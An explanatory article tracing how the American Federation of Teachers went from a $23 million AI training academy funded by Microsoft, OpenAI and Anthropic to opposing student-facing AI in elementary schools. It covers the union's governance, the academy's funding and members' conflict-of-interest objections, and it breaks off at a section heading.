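# How the American Federation of Teachers moved from partnering with AI companies to restricting AI in classrooms

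## The union and its AI policy before the partnership

In July 2025 the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), the second-largest teachers' union in the United States, joined with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic to create what Education Week (2026) described as a five-year, $23 million academy for training teachers in artificial intelligence. In May 2026 the union's president, Randi Weingarten, called on elementary schools to stop giving pupils AI tools, and in July its delegates adopted that position as union policy. The union kept the academy, and it announced legally enforceable safety and privacy agreements with Microsoft in September (AFT, 2026) and with Anthropic in November (AFT, 2026).

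### The union and who makes its policy

The AFT, founded in 1916, represents schoolteachers, classroom aides and other school staff, college faculty, government employees and nurses. The union represents 1.88 million people in more than 3,000 locals, according to the AFT's *About Us*. Its AI resolutions therefore cover hospitals and public offices as well as schools, and only part of each resolution concerns children.

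The National Education Association (NEA) is the larger union, with 2.8 million members according to Sparks (2026), in *The American Federation of Teachers Has Outlined its Latest Priorities*. Its members work in education from preschool to university, and more than 7,000 delegates meet every summer to set policy, according to the NEA's *Aspiring Educators Benefits of Membership*. The AFT's delegates, about 3,000 in 2026, meet every second summer. Unlike the AFT, the NEA limits how long its officers may serve. Sawchuk (2014), in *State of the Teachers’ Unions*, described state affiliates as the strong players in the NEA, whereas internal parties, or caucuses, steered the AFT and its New York City affiliate dominated it. That affiliate, the United Federation of Teachers (UFT), is a partner in the academy and in both of the 2026 agreements.

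Under the AFT's *Constitution and Bylaws* (2024), the convention elects the president, two other national officers and 43 vice presidents, who together form the executive council. The council runs the union between conventions and must follow the convention's instructions, with some latitude over spending. Both bodies have set AI policy. Convention delegates adopted resolutions on AI in July 2024 and July 2026, and the council adopted one in June 2023. In the AFT's *On the Formation of a National Academy for AI Instruction*, the council endorsed the academy on July 22, 2025, two weeks after the union had announced it and a year before the next regular convention.

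The AFT's AI policy does not bind schools. Affiliates write their own constitutions, which must not conflict with the national one. They also elect their own officers, and locals bargain with their own employers, so an affiliate's position on AI can differ from the national union's. A convention resolution commits the AFT to campaign for a goal and to help its affiliates negotiate for it. In 2024, for instance, the Cincinnati Federation of Teachers won an AFT grant to support teacher committees that would draft an AI policy for the local's contract.

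Weingarten has led the union since 2008. Delegates re-elected her in July 2026 to a tenth two-year term, and only Albert Shanker, president from 1974 to 1997, has served longer. Formally, she carries out the decisions of the convention and the council. But she can also announce a policy before they act on it, as she did with the May 2026 plan, which delegates adopted seven weeks later, so her speeches and columns are worth reading alongside the resolutions.

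### What kind of AI is at issue

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images or other material on request, using patterns learned from very large amounts of existing work. A chatbot is a generative AI program that people use through conversation. The best known, ChatGPT, came out in November 2022. Chatbots can write a passable school essay in seconds, but they can also fluently state falsehoods, which developers call "hallucinating". An AI tutor is a chatbot designed to teach, for example by giving hints or explaining a mistake rather than giving the answer.

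The most important distinction for the union's later policy is between student-facing AI, which students use themselves, and teacher-facing AI, which school staff use for their own work. The same product can be either, depending on who uses it. The AFT's June 2024 guidance, *Commonsense Guardrails for Using Advanced Technology in Schools*, presents an example of each as good practice. Teachers in Wichita, Kansas, used Microsoft's Copilot to adapt lessons for students with special educational needs and to list accommodations that might help them. In Rhode Island, a small group of 11th- and 12th-graders learning about event planning used ChatGPT to write material for an imaginary venue, then made pictures for it through their teacher's Copilot or Google Gemini account.

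### From ChatGPT to the first deals

The AFT's executive council adopted the resolution *Social Media, Artificial Intelligence and Generative Artificial Intelligence* on June 1, 2023, six months after ChatGPT appeared. The council treated the new chatbots and social media as one problem, arguing that technology companies had put profit ahead of the public, harming young users, and that regulators were too slow. It asked governments for strict privacy and safety rules and wanted developers held accountable for real-world harm. For schools, it asked only for research and guidelines.

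Weingarten told the same meeting that school districts trying to ban generative AI would fail, because hundreds of versions existed and their output was becoming harder to detect. "It will not go away," she said, according to the AFT's *AI resolution aims to help build ‘guardrails’*. The union's 2026 policy does not reverse these remarks, which addressed a narrower question. Her example was a student who hands in a ChatGPT essay on the War of 1812, and she argued that a school cannot enforce a ban on something students can reach anywhere. There is no sign that the council discussed whether a school should itself give a chatbot to a seven-year-old.

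Four months later the union made its first deal with an AI company, GPTZero, which sells a detector that estimates whether a machine produced a piece of writing. The AFT announced in October 2023 that the first 15,000 teachers to register would get unlimited use of the detector for the school year, and that all members would have early access to newer tools and to joint workshops. The AFT was paying GPTZero for the more specialized tools, according to CBS News' *American Federation of Teachers partners with AI identification platform, GPTZero*. As part of the announcement, the union also expanded its work with NewsGuard, a firm that rates the reliability of news sites and had worked with the union since 2022.

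Neither the AFT nor GPTZero presented the detector as a way to keep AI out of schoolwork. Edward Tian, GPTZero's co-founder, said he wanted teachers to stop thinking of AI use as plagiarism, and one of the company's tools let students disclose where they had used it. Weingarten told CBS News that nobody can stop innovation: "You need to ride it and harness it." The choice of product was a little odd, since she had told the council in June that detection was getting harder. Some promoters of classroom AI attacked the deal, calling GPTZero unreliable, according to *American Federation of Teachers (AFT) Partnerships with Ed Tech Companies, 2022-25*, a critical timeline of the union's dealings with technology firms.

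Few members had much experience with generative AI at this point. That October, *AFT President Randi Weingarten says AI can be a powerful tool* (Fore and Suarez, 2023) reported a survey for the union in which three in four schoolteachers said their students had never used it for learning in class, and 76% said they had never used it for their own work. Among college instructors, 58% said that they or their students were using it. The survey also found that 85% of teachers wanted more say over how technology enters the classroom. The early policy was mostly about a technology that had not yet reached schools, and it could not have addressed evidence about pupils that nobody had collected.

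Weingarten set out her view in a column of October 15, 2023, which the AFT (2023) also published. She hoped AI would tailor lessons to each student, cut paperwork and correct grammar and spelling, freeing teachers to judge students' arguments. She worried about racial bias, data privacy, cheating and a wider gap between rich and poor schools. She also thought AI could deepen the loneliness already common among young people, a concern that became far more important in 2026. She concluded that technology should "supplement, not supplant, educators" and that the country needed more partnerships between educators and industry.

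In December 2023, the AFL-CIO, the national federation of unions to which the AFT belongs, agreed with Microsoft to exchange information about AI, bring workers' views to the company's developers and press jointly for policies on skills. Microsoft also committed to a neutrality framework, under which it would respect employees' right to form or join AFL-CIO unions (Microsoft, 2023). The AFT's part was small, and involved exploring career and technical education with Microsoft. Workshops for particular occupations were planned from 2024 through 2026.

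At a labor conference in January 2024, Weingarten described the union and technology companies as needing each other. In her remarks, which the timeline reproduces, she said that the companies had set out some twenty years earlier to replace teachers, had failed, and had then found that they needed educators to make money. The union had learned from this that "you can work with people, even if you don't like them".

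### The guardrails and the resolution of 2024

The "Commonsense Guardrails" of June 2024 were the union's first detailed advice to schools on AI. A committee of classroom teachers, support staff and local union officers wrote them, basing them on six core values: safety and privacy, human interaction, decisions by educators, equity, democracy, and what they called digital citizenship and balance.

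The practical advice is that districts should check that a website or program complies with privacy law before students use it, and that the teachers who will use a product should try it first and make the final choice. In class, the teacher should introduce a subject without AI, so that students know enough to notice when the software is wrong. Each assignment should then carry one of three rules. Under "full use", students may use AI throughout if they credit it and check the results. Under "partial use", they may use it only for specified work, on the same conditions. Under "no use", any use of AI counts as plagiarism. Software may help with grading, but a teacher should make the final judgment of a student's performance.

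The committee also suggested less screen time overall, with regular breaks, a weekly day without technology, and more handwriting and discussion. It wrote that students "should do their own thinking, reasoning and writing". Two of the complaints behind the 2026 plan, about screen time and about AI doing students' thinking, had already appeared in 2024 as classroom advice.

The guardrails came with more than $200,000 in grants to 11 local unions and their districts. Most of the projects were for training staff or writing policy, and one, in Ojai, California, addressed social media and included holders for students' phones. Some had students use AI. The UFT, for example, planned to use an AI program to help students retain what they had learned, and to have students teach one another how to use AI responsibly.

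In July, some 3,500 delegates met in Houston and passed 44 resolutions, according to *AFT's Assembly Featured Kamala Harris, Debates on the Israel-Hamas War, and More* (Stanford, 2024). The executive council had drafted the main resolution on AI. The AFT's book of proposals lists two more from the UFT, one on ethical use in schools and one on training. In the resolution that passed, the AFT's *Artificial Intelligence*, delegates demanded "a union seat at the table" when governments and employers make rules for AI or buy it. They declared AI's effects at work a mandatory subject of bargaining, meaning one that labor law requires employers to negotiate over. They also asked for training, equal access to AI in rich and poor communities, and regulation of privacy, bias and deepfakes.

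NEA delegates had already approved their own AI policy statement on July 4, as NEA (2024) reported, and Stanford judged that the AFT's resolution mirrored it.

Neither AFT document would have kept AI away from young children, because neither sets a minimum age or rules out AI in any grade. The committee did refer to "schools and grade levels that allow the use of advanced technology", which implies that some might not. A first-grade teacher could also have marked every assignment "no use", but that was left to the teacher. The committee's only test for classroom software was that it must demand a high level of interaction from the student, so that children would not sit and watch a screen. That test excludes videos but easily admits chatbots, which do nothing until the child types or speaks.

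The second core value, that technology must not replace direct contact between students and educators, could support the later policy. The AFT's July 2026 resolution, *Preparing for the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, uses much the same reasoning to oppose student-facing AI in elementary schools. Two other commitments from 2024 are harder to reconcile with that position. One is the educator's authority to decide "when, whether and how" to use technology, which conflicts somewhat with the union opposing a whole class of tools in the lower grades. The other is equal access. Delegates in 2024 feared that some children would get less AI than others, but the union later came to fear almost the opposite for the youngest children.

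The 2024 resolution also committed the union to working with technology developers. That August, the AFT and Microsoft held a three-day symposium on AI in education in Chicago. According to the timeline, the union acknowledged on the social network X during the symposium that Microsoft was paying for part of its AI work, but did not say how much. Weingarten met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that year, and in December the union and OpenAI began a series of training sessions for teachers.

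## The 2025 partnership and the case for a seat at the table

On July 8, 2025, the AFT, the UFT and the three companies announced the National Academy for AI Instruction at the UFT's headquarters in Manhattan. The AFT promised free AI training to all its members, beginning with those in K-12 schools. According to its announcement, it hoped to support 400,000 educators, about a tenth of the country's teachers, within five years. K-12 Dive, a trade news site, reported that the academy would later open to all educators.

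### Who proposed the academy and who runs it

The idea came from Roy Bahat, who heads Bloomberg Beta, a venture capital fund that invests in machine-learning start-ups. Bahat also lectures at the business school of the University of California, Berkeley, and pays dues to an AFT local there. He had earlier helped start the talks between Microsoft and the labor movement, according to TechInformed. The critical timeline of the union's technology partnerships dates his pitch to January 2025, when he met Weingarten and another AFT official at a labor conference in Las Vegas. He had studied the training centers that unions run for culinary workers and the building trades. The employers who hire the trainees usually pay for those centers under a union contract, whereas the academy's money comes from companies that sell the tools it teaches.

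Weingarten traced the academy further back, to Microsoft's 2023 agreement with the AFL-CIO. She said in the announcement that the union and Microsoft had held joint symposiums for two summers without reaching enough teachers. "We went to them — they didn't come to us," she told the Associated Press, as Gecker (2025) reported in *Why OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic are funding millions in teacher training*. She first met Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, in 2023, and later approached OpenAI because she wanted training sessions to be able to use any company's tools. Her account fits with Bahat's role, although it leaves out that Bahat, who suggested the academy, invests in AI companies for a living.

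OpenAI was the first company to pledge money. Weingarten, UFT president Michael Mulgrew, and Sam Altman signed an agreement on June 10, 2025, according to OpenAI's *Working with 400,000 teachers to shape the future of AI in schools* (2025). The AFT's executive council endorsed the academy six weeks later.

The AFT leads the academy together with what its announcement called "a coalition of public and private stakeholders". In the resolution of July 22, the AFT's council added that the union would remain the "lead educational voice" and that educators would have strong representation on decision-making bodies. Neither text specifies the size of the board or whether the companies have seats on it. The union named only one board member, Bahat, at the launch, and the timeline's author could find no others in August 2025. The parties had not published their contracts either. Outsiders therefore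 cannot check how the union's leadership works in practice.

### The money

Microsoft promised $12.5 million over five years. OpenAI promised $10 million over the same period, with $8 million in cash and $2 million in engineering help, computing access and technical guidance. Anthropic promised $500,000 for the first year only, an AFT spokesman told CBS News for its report *Teachers union partners with Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to launch AI-training academy*. CNN (2025) reported that Anthropic might give more later, but mistakenly put the first-year sum at $500 million.

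The companies' pledges total $23 million, the entire announced budget. The council's resolution describes a wider group of supporters, including philanthropic organizations and public bodies, and commits the union to finding "sustainable funding", but at the launch only the companies had specified amounts.

The budget comes to $57.50 for each of the 400,000 educators, and it also has to cover the New York site and the further centers the union expects to open by 2030. That might pay for an online course or a short workshop, but not for months of coaching. That autumn, the NEA accepted a much smaller grant from Microsoft, $325,000, to help develop short online courses. It aimed to train at least 10,000 members in the school year, which comes to $32.50 each. An NEA official told Gecker that the union had tailored the deal "very surgically", mindful of what a technology company gains when people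 learn about its products.

Microsoft's contribution to the academy is a minor expense for the company, about 0.3% of the $4 billion it has set aside for Microsoft Elevate, a program of AI training, research and free tools for schools and other organizations.

### What the companies said they wanted

Microsoft was fairly open about wanting teachers' feedback in return. Smith said in the launch announcement that teachers would learn to use AI better and could tell technology companies how to make AI that "better serves kids". A year later, Naria Santa Lucia, who represented Microsoft on a panel with Weingarten, similarly said the company aimed to train teachers and collect their feedback, according to Share My Lesson, the AFT's website for lesson materials. She added that Microsoft was not pushing tools for students without safeguards.

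OpenAI's ambitions were broader. Rami (2025) reported in *National AI training hub for educators to open* that its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, compared the academy to the 1930s government programs that brought electricity to more Americans. At the launch event, he said that students would need new skills for what he called the intelligence age, and that the way to reach them was through their teachers. OpenAI also promised the academy's educators and course developers priority access to its technology, including future education tools, and credits for building classroom software on its models. Its engineers would help connect AI tools to the academy's own platform and to "schools' learning systems". Connecting AI to school systems goes beyond teaching adults about it, because students usually receive and hand in work through them.

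Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark argued for giving teachers the knowledge and tools to guide their students because the way educators first encounter AI "will shape teaching for generations to come". That is an equally good reason for an AI company to try to reach teachers early.

None of the three companies named sales as a goal, but reporters did. CNN pointed out that the companies could get their products in front of teachers and students across the country, and noted that Google's Chromebook laptops owe much of their success to their popularity in classrooms. Gecker described the exchange as money for a chance to "make inroads into schools". A company can want both better teaching and more customers, so a commercial motive doesn't mean the stated aims were insincere. But the companies would meet the commercial aim if teachers became regular users, whether or not the products changed.

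### What the academy has delivered

Courses began in New York in September 2025. By spring 2026 the academy had offered more than 20 trainings that count toward the continuing education New York State requires of many teachers, according to the UFT's *National Academy for AI Instruction*. The trainings cover topics including an introduction to AI, special education, teaching pupils who are learning English, and critical thinking and "cognitive offloading" (handing a mental task to a tool). Teachers can also earn digital badges in subjects such as ethics and safety, or writing chatbot prompts that produce useful lesson plans.

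Lehane had told CNN that the training would combine general knowledge about AI with instruction in the three companies' tools. The one early workshop that a reporter described in detail used a wider range of tools. On a Saturday in September 2025, about 50 teachers from a San Antonio school district that employs some 7,000 spent three hours making lesson plans with ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and two products designed for schools. A first-grade teacher left with a plan for illustrated flashcards in English and Spanish. Gecker called the workshop an AFT training, but the Associated Press's photo caption called it a "Microsoft AI skilling event", so it is a little unclear whose event it was.

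A session in New York on March 18, 2026 was more advanced. About 50 teachers learned to build AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with several steps, as Sparks (2026) reported in *Teachers Move Beyond AI Basics to More Sophisticated Instructional Uses*. A science teacher wanted an agent that would search his lessons for gaps and confusing wording. Others built agents to write letters to parents, tailored to each student and following district and union guidelines. Some experts told Sparks that such an agent, which learns details about families and imitates the teacher's style, could leave teachers remembering less about their own students. (A photo caption with the article describes this as the academy's first training session, which does not fit with the UFT's record of courses since September.)

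Nearly all of this AI is for teachers, which helps explain how the union could keep the academy in 2026 while opposing chatbots for young children. Teachers can plan a lesson with AI without having their students use it. Linda Noble, a New York teacher, used a chatbot to devise an exercise in which her students played Second World War diplomats and negotiated across a table. She described it at a June 2026 panel where Weingarten also spoke, according to the AFT's *In the AI revolution, who gets to lead the nation's classrooms?* (2026).

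The union does not appear to have published how many people have been trained. Besides the two sessions of about 50, the known figure is "hundreds" of educators at a three-day UFT event during the launch, which included six hours on AI. The target of 400,000 in five years requires an average of 80,000 a year. That would take about 30 sessions of 50 teachers every week, so most teachers have to be trained online.

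The union has described its goal for the 400,000 educators in different ways. It promised to "support" them in its launch announcement, and in June 2026 it wrote of training them. The academy's page on the union's lesson site, Share My Lesson's *National Academy for AI Instruction*, uses the word "reach" and offers recorded webinars that members can watch at any time. A teacher who has watched one webinar has arguably been reached, but that is very different from spending a day building an agent. Without attendance figures and a definition of who counts, nobody outside the academy can tell whether it is on course.

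### Which table?

The union has used the phrase "a seat at the table" to mean several things. In the 2024 resolution, it meant having a say in the rules for AI and in decisions to buy it. At the union's symposium with Microsoft that August, members wore T-shirts with the phrase above the words "collective bargaining", according to the timeline.

The best-known use of the phrase, from July 2025, was broader still. Sparks (2025), in *AFT’s Randi Weingarten on Kids’ Screen Time, AI, and Engaging Conservatives*, wrote that Weingarten wanted members to keep "a seat at the table" in national discussions of education policy and of technology in schools. When Sparks asked her about the phrase, Weingarten talked about winning over teachers and parents of different political views and did not mention technology companies.

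In its *National Academy for AI Instruction FAQs*, written to answer members' questions about the deal, the AFT applied to AI companies the old saying that you are either at the table or on the menu. The union described the partnerships as a matter of "strategic necessity, not blind trust" and said that without them it risked being left out of decisions that affect its members.

The difference matters because the law generally requires a school district to negotiate in good faith with a teachers' union over pay and working conditions, at least in states that give teachers bargaining rights. A software company has no such duty toward the teachers who use its products, so it can listen to them without changing anything.

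### The union's argument, premise by premise

The case for the partnership is spread over the FAQ, the council's resolution and an email that Weingarten sent to members on launch day. It rests on four premises: AI is already in schools, the federal government will not protect teachers from its harms, people who stay out of the discussions do not shape the result, and the union can take the companies' money without accepting their control. If all four hold, working with the companies looks better than staying away.

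In the email the AFT sent on July 8, Weingarten described AI as already shaping how teachers plan lessons and how students learn. By 2025, six in ten teachers were using AI tools, nearly double the share a year earlier, according to a national survey by Education Week's research center that Sparks cited. But in a Gallup and Walton Family Foundation survey released in May 2026, nearly 70% of teachers said they had received no guidance on using AI for one-to-one instruction or tutoring.

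These figures are a good reason to train teachers, but they provide less information about students, and least about the youngest. Teachers still used AI mostly for basic lesson planning and administration, which is no evidence that seven-year-olds are using chatbots or that a school could not decide against it. New York City's education department blocked ChatGPT on school devices in 2023 and lifted the block within months. That lends some support to the view that schools cannot shut AI out, although the city itself chose to reverse its decision. The premise describes the situation in 2025, and a program that aims to train a tenth of the country's teachers will also help to change that situation.

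**The federal government will not protect teachers.** In her email, Weingarten cited the Trump administration's hostility to public education and a budget law that had "attempted to block all AI regulation for a decade", and concluded, "No one is going to help us but us." The attempt failed, and states remained free to regulate AI. But she was right that no federal rules for AI in classrooms were coming soon. According to the AFT, there were still none in June 2026. The administration had instead encouraged companies to pay for AI education, and more than 100 had signed up by October 2025.

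If Washington will not act, a union can turn to state legislatures and its own contracts, and the council's resolution commits the AFT to both. The Hollywood actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, struck for 118 days in 2023 and won 18 pages of contract language on AI copies of performers, as one of its officers told the AFT's AI symposium on July 24, 2025. Teachers cannot easily do the same, because the actors bargained with the studios that wanted to use the technology on them, whereas teachers bargain with school districts, and many states forbid them to strike. A contract with one district can restrict what that district buys, but it cannot change a product that thousands of districts use. Federal inaction is therefore a reason to deal with the companies directly, but not to take their money.

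**Union leaders wanted educators to help shape AI.** At the same symposium, Weingarten cited social media as a technology that had harmed children and argued that educators who got involved early could make AI turn out better. Mulgrew similarly said in the UFT's *AI academy launches* that "technology is routinely weaponized against us," and he presented the academy as a way to take control of it.

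The comparison with social media is suggestive, but it cannot show that teachers' involvement would have prevented the harm. Weingarten's own account of January 2024, in which the companies failed to replace teachers and then found that they needed them, partly weakens the case for a seat at the table. If it is right, teachers had considerable power over the outcome before anyone offered them a seat, because a product that teachers will not use is hard to sell to schools. Teachers can also have influence outside the companies' meetings, for instance when a school board votes on a purchase. The case for a seat is most convincing for decisions that only a developer can make, such as what a chatbot stores about a child or whether a company uses a teacher's materials to train its next model.

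Weingarten made this narrower case well in her July interview with Sparks. Asked what teachers most urgently needed to understand about AI, she answered "Privacy" and said it was unfair to leave the problem to individual teachers, who lack the power to solve it. The March 2026 session supported her point. Teachers there were trying to give their agents enough detail about students' disabilities to be useful while protecting the students' identities, and they could not always tell what a given tool did with the data. An agreement with the developer might remove that difficulty, which better training does not.

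**Company money need not bring company control.** The union owns the training materials, sessions can include any company's tools, and the AFT says in its FAQ that it will not endorse a particular company. John Holleran, who teaches at the academy, said in June 2026 that the companies do not help develop course content, though their representatives sometimes visit to answer questions and hear from teachers. Sparks reported that teachers train other teachers with limited support from developers. But the companies are not completely separate from the academy's teaching. The academy's page on Share My Lesson offers tools and "learning paths" from all three companies, and a team lead from Microsoft Elevate explained the merits of AI agents to Sparks for her report on the March session.

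The union's later conduct is better evidence than its assurances that the funders' money had not silenced it. In May 2026, less than a year into a five-year deal, Weingarten proposed keeping student-facing AI out of elementary schools and taxing large technology companies. Neither proposal was in the funders' interest.

Funding can also have a less obvious influence. An academy funded by AI developers, with a target for how many people it trains in AI, has little reason to find that teachers would be better off using less of it. The academy does teach about risks, as its course on cognitive offloading shows, but it is still teaching people to use AI, even if carefully. Some members rejected the money outright for similar reasons. It is also unclear whether the union could leave the partnership, though it has ended a funding arrangement once before. It took more than $7.3 million from the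 Gates Foundation between 2009 and 2014, and Weingarten ended the arrangement after members objected, according to the timeline.

The AFT could have funded the academy on its own, though not easily, so "strategic necessity" overstates the case. Weingarten told the Associated Press that nobody else was helping. The timeline counters that the union did not need help, since it had received $220 million in dues in the year to mid-2024 and held $60 million in investments. The academy's budget averages $4.6 million a year, about 2% of those dues. But the union's surplus that year was only $3 million, so it would have had to cut other spending, draw on its investments or build something smaller.

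### What influence would have to mean

Even if every premise holds, the argument works only if a seat gives the union influence as well as access. Microsoft and OpenAI had good reason to want teachers' opinions anyway, because they help the companies make products that schools will buy. A union that passes on such opinions is doing useful market research. It has influence if teachers' requests lead a company to do something it would not otherwise have done, on a matter that teachers or their students care about. It also helps if someone can enforce the result, since a company can quietly drop a voluntary promise when its plans change.

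By that standard, the academy's first year produced few publicly visible results. Company representatives came to hear from teachers, and a Microsoft executive told the July 2025 symposium, "We’re not doing our jobs at Microsoft if we’re not listening to you." But the AFT's June 2026 article on the academy gives no example of a product that changed as a result.

The safety and privacy agreements of autumn 2026 are much stronger evidence. Weingarten had named this goal in July 2025, when she told Sparks that "we have to have digital agreements with the companies". Fourteen months later, after what the AFT called months of intense negotiations, the union had an enforceable agreement with Microsoft. It announced another with Anthropic two months later.

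It is hard to say how much of this the union achieved through its seat at the table. The academy gave it regular contact with both companies. But by the time they signed, the union had publicly shown that it was willing to campaign against their products in elementary schools, which may have influenced them at least as much as a year of workshops. Money does not seem to explain which companies signed, since OpenAI pledged twenty times as much to the academy as Anthropic did and was a party to neither agreement.

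## Members' objection to taking money from AI companies

Some AFT members objected to the union's dealings with technology companies before the academy existed. In 2023 Nolan Higdon and Susan Maret, faculty members at the University of California, Santa Cruz, publicly opposed the NewsGuard deal, according to *American Federation of Teachers (AFT) Partnerships with Ed Tech Companies, 2022-25*. They wanted schools to teach students to judge the news critically, rather than leave the job to a company. When the union announced the academy in July 2025, Higdon called it "a betrayal of the foundational principles of organized labor" in Truthdig's *Randi Weingarten's AI Betrayal*. By early October, three of the AFT's California affiliates had voted to oppose the union taking the companies' money.

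### The California resolutions and the New York letter

On September 17, 2025, the House of Representatives of United Teachers Los Angeles (UTLA) and the Assembly of United Educators of San Francisco (UESF) each approved a resolution on the academy. According to CFT (2025), the AFT's state federation in California, both bodies said they "oppose AFT's acceptance of $23 million" from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The identical wording and date suggest that members in the two cities worked together. They objected to the source of the money, and it is unclear whether they would have accepted an academy that the union paid for itself.

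The CFT's State Council went further on October 4. It opposed AFT leaders' decision to take money from education technology companies, a group in which it included all three funders. It barred CFT staff and elected officers from accepting pay from such companies or taking part in events they sponsor, and required them to get the executive council's approval before helping with any AFT project that such a company subsidizes. It also called on the AFT to give members "full transparency" about its legal and financial partnerships with these companies.

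The ban covers only CFT staff and officers, so California teachers can still take academy courses. As a state federation, the CFT cannot make the national union return a grant or publish a contract. It can withhold its help, which might slow an academy meant to reach teachers across the country.

The CFT listed the critical timeline among its sources and repeated one of its suspicions, that technology companies had secretly paid for some of the AFT's 2024 grants to locals for AI projects. The AFT had earlier used the same grant fund to pass on money from the Gates Foundation, and after the Microsoft agreement it began asking locals for projects on education technology. The timeline acknowledged that this proves nothing, and the CFT wrote only that the money "may have" come from the companies. The AFT could settle the question by disclosing who paid for the grants.

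The objection from New York was milder. Also on September 17, Kyle DeAngelis, an elementary school teacher, handed Weingarten an open letter and a copy of Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* at the UFT's headquarters. DeAngelis had written the letter with Lauren Monaco. Both were chapter leaders, who represent the union's members in a school. The Movement of Rank and File Educators (MORE), an opposition caucus within the UFT, published the letter.

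In *An Open Letter to AFT President Randi Weingarten* (2025), they complained that the union had launched the academy with little input from members like them, but they did not ask it to close the academy or return the money. They wanted teachers there to learn about racial bias in AI tools, the poorly paid workers abroad who helped train chatbots, the use of AI against unions, and the water and electricity that data centers consume. They wrote that the academy should not be "just a rubber stamp for tech companies". Members of the caucus later went further and joined a coalition that demands a two-year moratorium on AI in New York City's schools. More than 4,000 people have signed the coalition's petition, according to MORE-UFT.

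### What the AFT answered

The New York letter received an indirect answer at the academy's first seminar that autumn. "Everyone has concerns, and we're going to address them," said Vincent Pilato, the academy's chief operating officer, according to Gothamist's *Teachers union debuts AI training partnership with big tech*. The two-day program covered safe and ethical use, and later courses included ethics and critical thinking. It is unclear whether teachers there also discuss data centers or the workers behind chatbots. In July 2026 the union adopted the environmental complaint as policy, when delegates demanded enforceable limits on the carbon emissions and water use of AI infrastructure. That demand was directed at companies and governments, whereas DeAngelis and Monaco had asked for a change in what the academy teaches.

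The AFT does not appear to have publicly answered the CFT's request for transparency. Its main statements about members' concerns date from launch day, two months before the first resolutions. In its FAQ, the AFT called questions about privacy, jobs and "the role of profit in public education" valid and "essential to raise". In an email to members (AFT, 2025), Weingarten acknowledged "legitimate concerns" about technology companies and defended "sometimes controversial" approaches. Both times, the union promised to press the companies for transparency. It did not promise to publish its own contracts with them, and there is no sign that it has published them since.

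Members know how much each company pledged and for how long, but not under what conditions. A contract might, for example, let a company stop paying if the union campaigns against its products, or commit the union to training a certain number of people. Either condition would make the members' case much stronger, and a contract with neither would help the union, so it is a little surprising that the AFT has not published the contracts.

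The California unions do not seem to have raised this objection at the July 2026 convention. UTLA submitted six of the 104 resolutions in the book of proposals that the AFT (2026) prepared for delegates, and the CFT submitted or co-sponsored five. Judging by their titles, none of these concerned the companies' money. The Washington Teachers' Union, which represents teachers in the District of Columbia, did complain that the AFT had "too close relationships" with AI companies, according to the AFT's *2026 Committee Reports Volume One* (2026).

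### Why the money might matter

The CFT called the AFT's funding from AI companies "a massive conflict of interest". A conflict of interest arises when someone with a duty to act for others also has an interest that could bias how they carry out that duty. It can exist even if nobody has behaved badly. For example, even an honest judge should not hear a case involving a company whose shares they own.

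The CFT argued that AI companies gain when schools adopt AI, so a union that depends on their money will be slower to resist. Members who try to keep an AI product out of their workplace would then lack the national union's full support. The CFT had in mind disputes over untested tools in classrooms and over employers' use of AI to manage or replace librarians, aides, teaching assistants and even teachers.

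The companies clearly have an interest in schools. Robin Lake, who directs the Center on Reinventing Public Education, told Gecker that such training programs "are run by companies that have a stake." Alex Sarlin, who co-hosts a podcast on education technology, described "a land-grab moment" in The 74's *Will new AI academy help teachers or just improve tech’s bottom line?* (2025). He said Google was already established in schools, while OpenAI and Anthropic made consumer products that teachers happened to use.

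The union's endorsement may be worth more to companies in that position than access to its members' classrooms. Alex Kotran, who heads the AI Education Project, told The 74 that the AFT's involvement could make AI training more acceptable to school district leaders, who often cannot tell whether a union will let its members attend. Kotran thought the training worthwhile, but called the companies' $23 million "a drop in the bucket" for businesses of their size, which, if he is right, makes the union's approval cheap for them.

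The claim that the union depends on the money is weaker, since the sum is small compared with its dues. The academy does depend on it, so any bias would probably appear there first. Matt Miller, a Spanish teacher in Indiana who writes books for teachers, told The 74 that training by AI companies tends to skip over students' use of AI to avoid thinking. "It all sort of funnels back to their product," he said. He was describing the companies' own sessions. The academy has a course on cognitive offloading, which suggests that it has so far done somewhat better.

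The CFT also pointed to the AFT's lesson site, Share My Lesson. Microsoft and Khan Academy, an online education nonprofit, can post there directly, and Khan Academy has used the site to publicize Khanmigo, a chatbot that runs on Microsoft's technology. Khan Academy calls it an "AI-powered teaching assistant", and its founder, Sal Khan, has compared the effect of AI to giving every classroom four or five graduate students to help the teacher, according to the timeline. The AFT represents classroom aides and thousands of graduate teaching assistants. Khan did not propose firing anyone, and most schools could never afford the help he described, but a district short of money might well see Khanmigo as a cheap substitute for aides. If the local union objected, the district could reply that the AFT's own website promotes Khanmigo.

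Evidence that members have lost the union's support is harder to find. The CFT did not name any local that had fought an AI product and failed to get the AFT's help. In July 2026 the AFT promised to fight for workers' right to refuse unsafe or untested AI that an employer adopts without consulting them, and to defend them against retaliation. This promise was not in the executive council's draft, and its wording closely follows a proposal from the Illinois Federation of Teachers. Someone who accepted the critics' argument would not have expected the AFT to make this promise, though the union still has to keep it.

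### The union's replies

The AFT has mostly replied that the companies do not control what the National Academy for AI Instruction teaches. The academy tells members on its website that the union "retains full control over content and messaging". Rob Weil, the AFT's director of research, policy and field programs, told The 74 that the union would work only with developers who were "agnostic about the tools", and that the relationship "can’t be about product selling". The first seminar supports Weil's account, since teachers there tried NotebookLM, a product of Google, which does not fund the academy.

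This is a good answer to the charge that the union is promoting its funders' products over others, but it does little to address the CFT's objection to the spread of untested AI tools, whoever makes them. An instructor can treat Google and Microsoft equally and still encourage teachers to use more AI, and all three funders stand to gain if the market grows.

Weingarten replied again in May 2026, saying the companies had "kept their promises" not to influence the curriculum (Sparks, 2026, *Teachers’ Union’s AI Plan Seeks ‘Big Tech Tax,’ Elementary Screen Bans*). She negotiated the deal and has an interest in defending it, but she was proposing a tax on large technology companies at the same event, so she had little reason to flatter them. She also said the companies had been slower to accept the union's safety and privacy standards because they would have to change their products.

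The companies probably had little reason to change the curriculum, since the academy was teaching people to use AI. A course that advised teachers to stop using a funder's product would be a harder test of whether the companies would interfere, but the academy does not seem to have offered one.

### Whether the objection changed the policy

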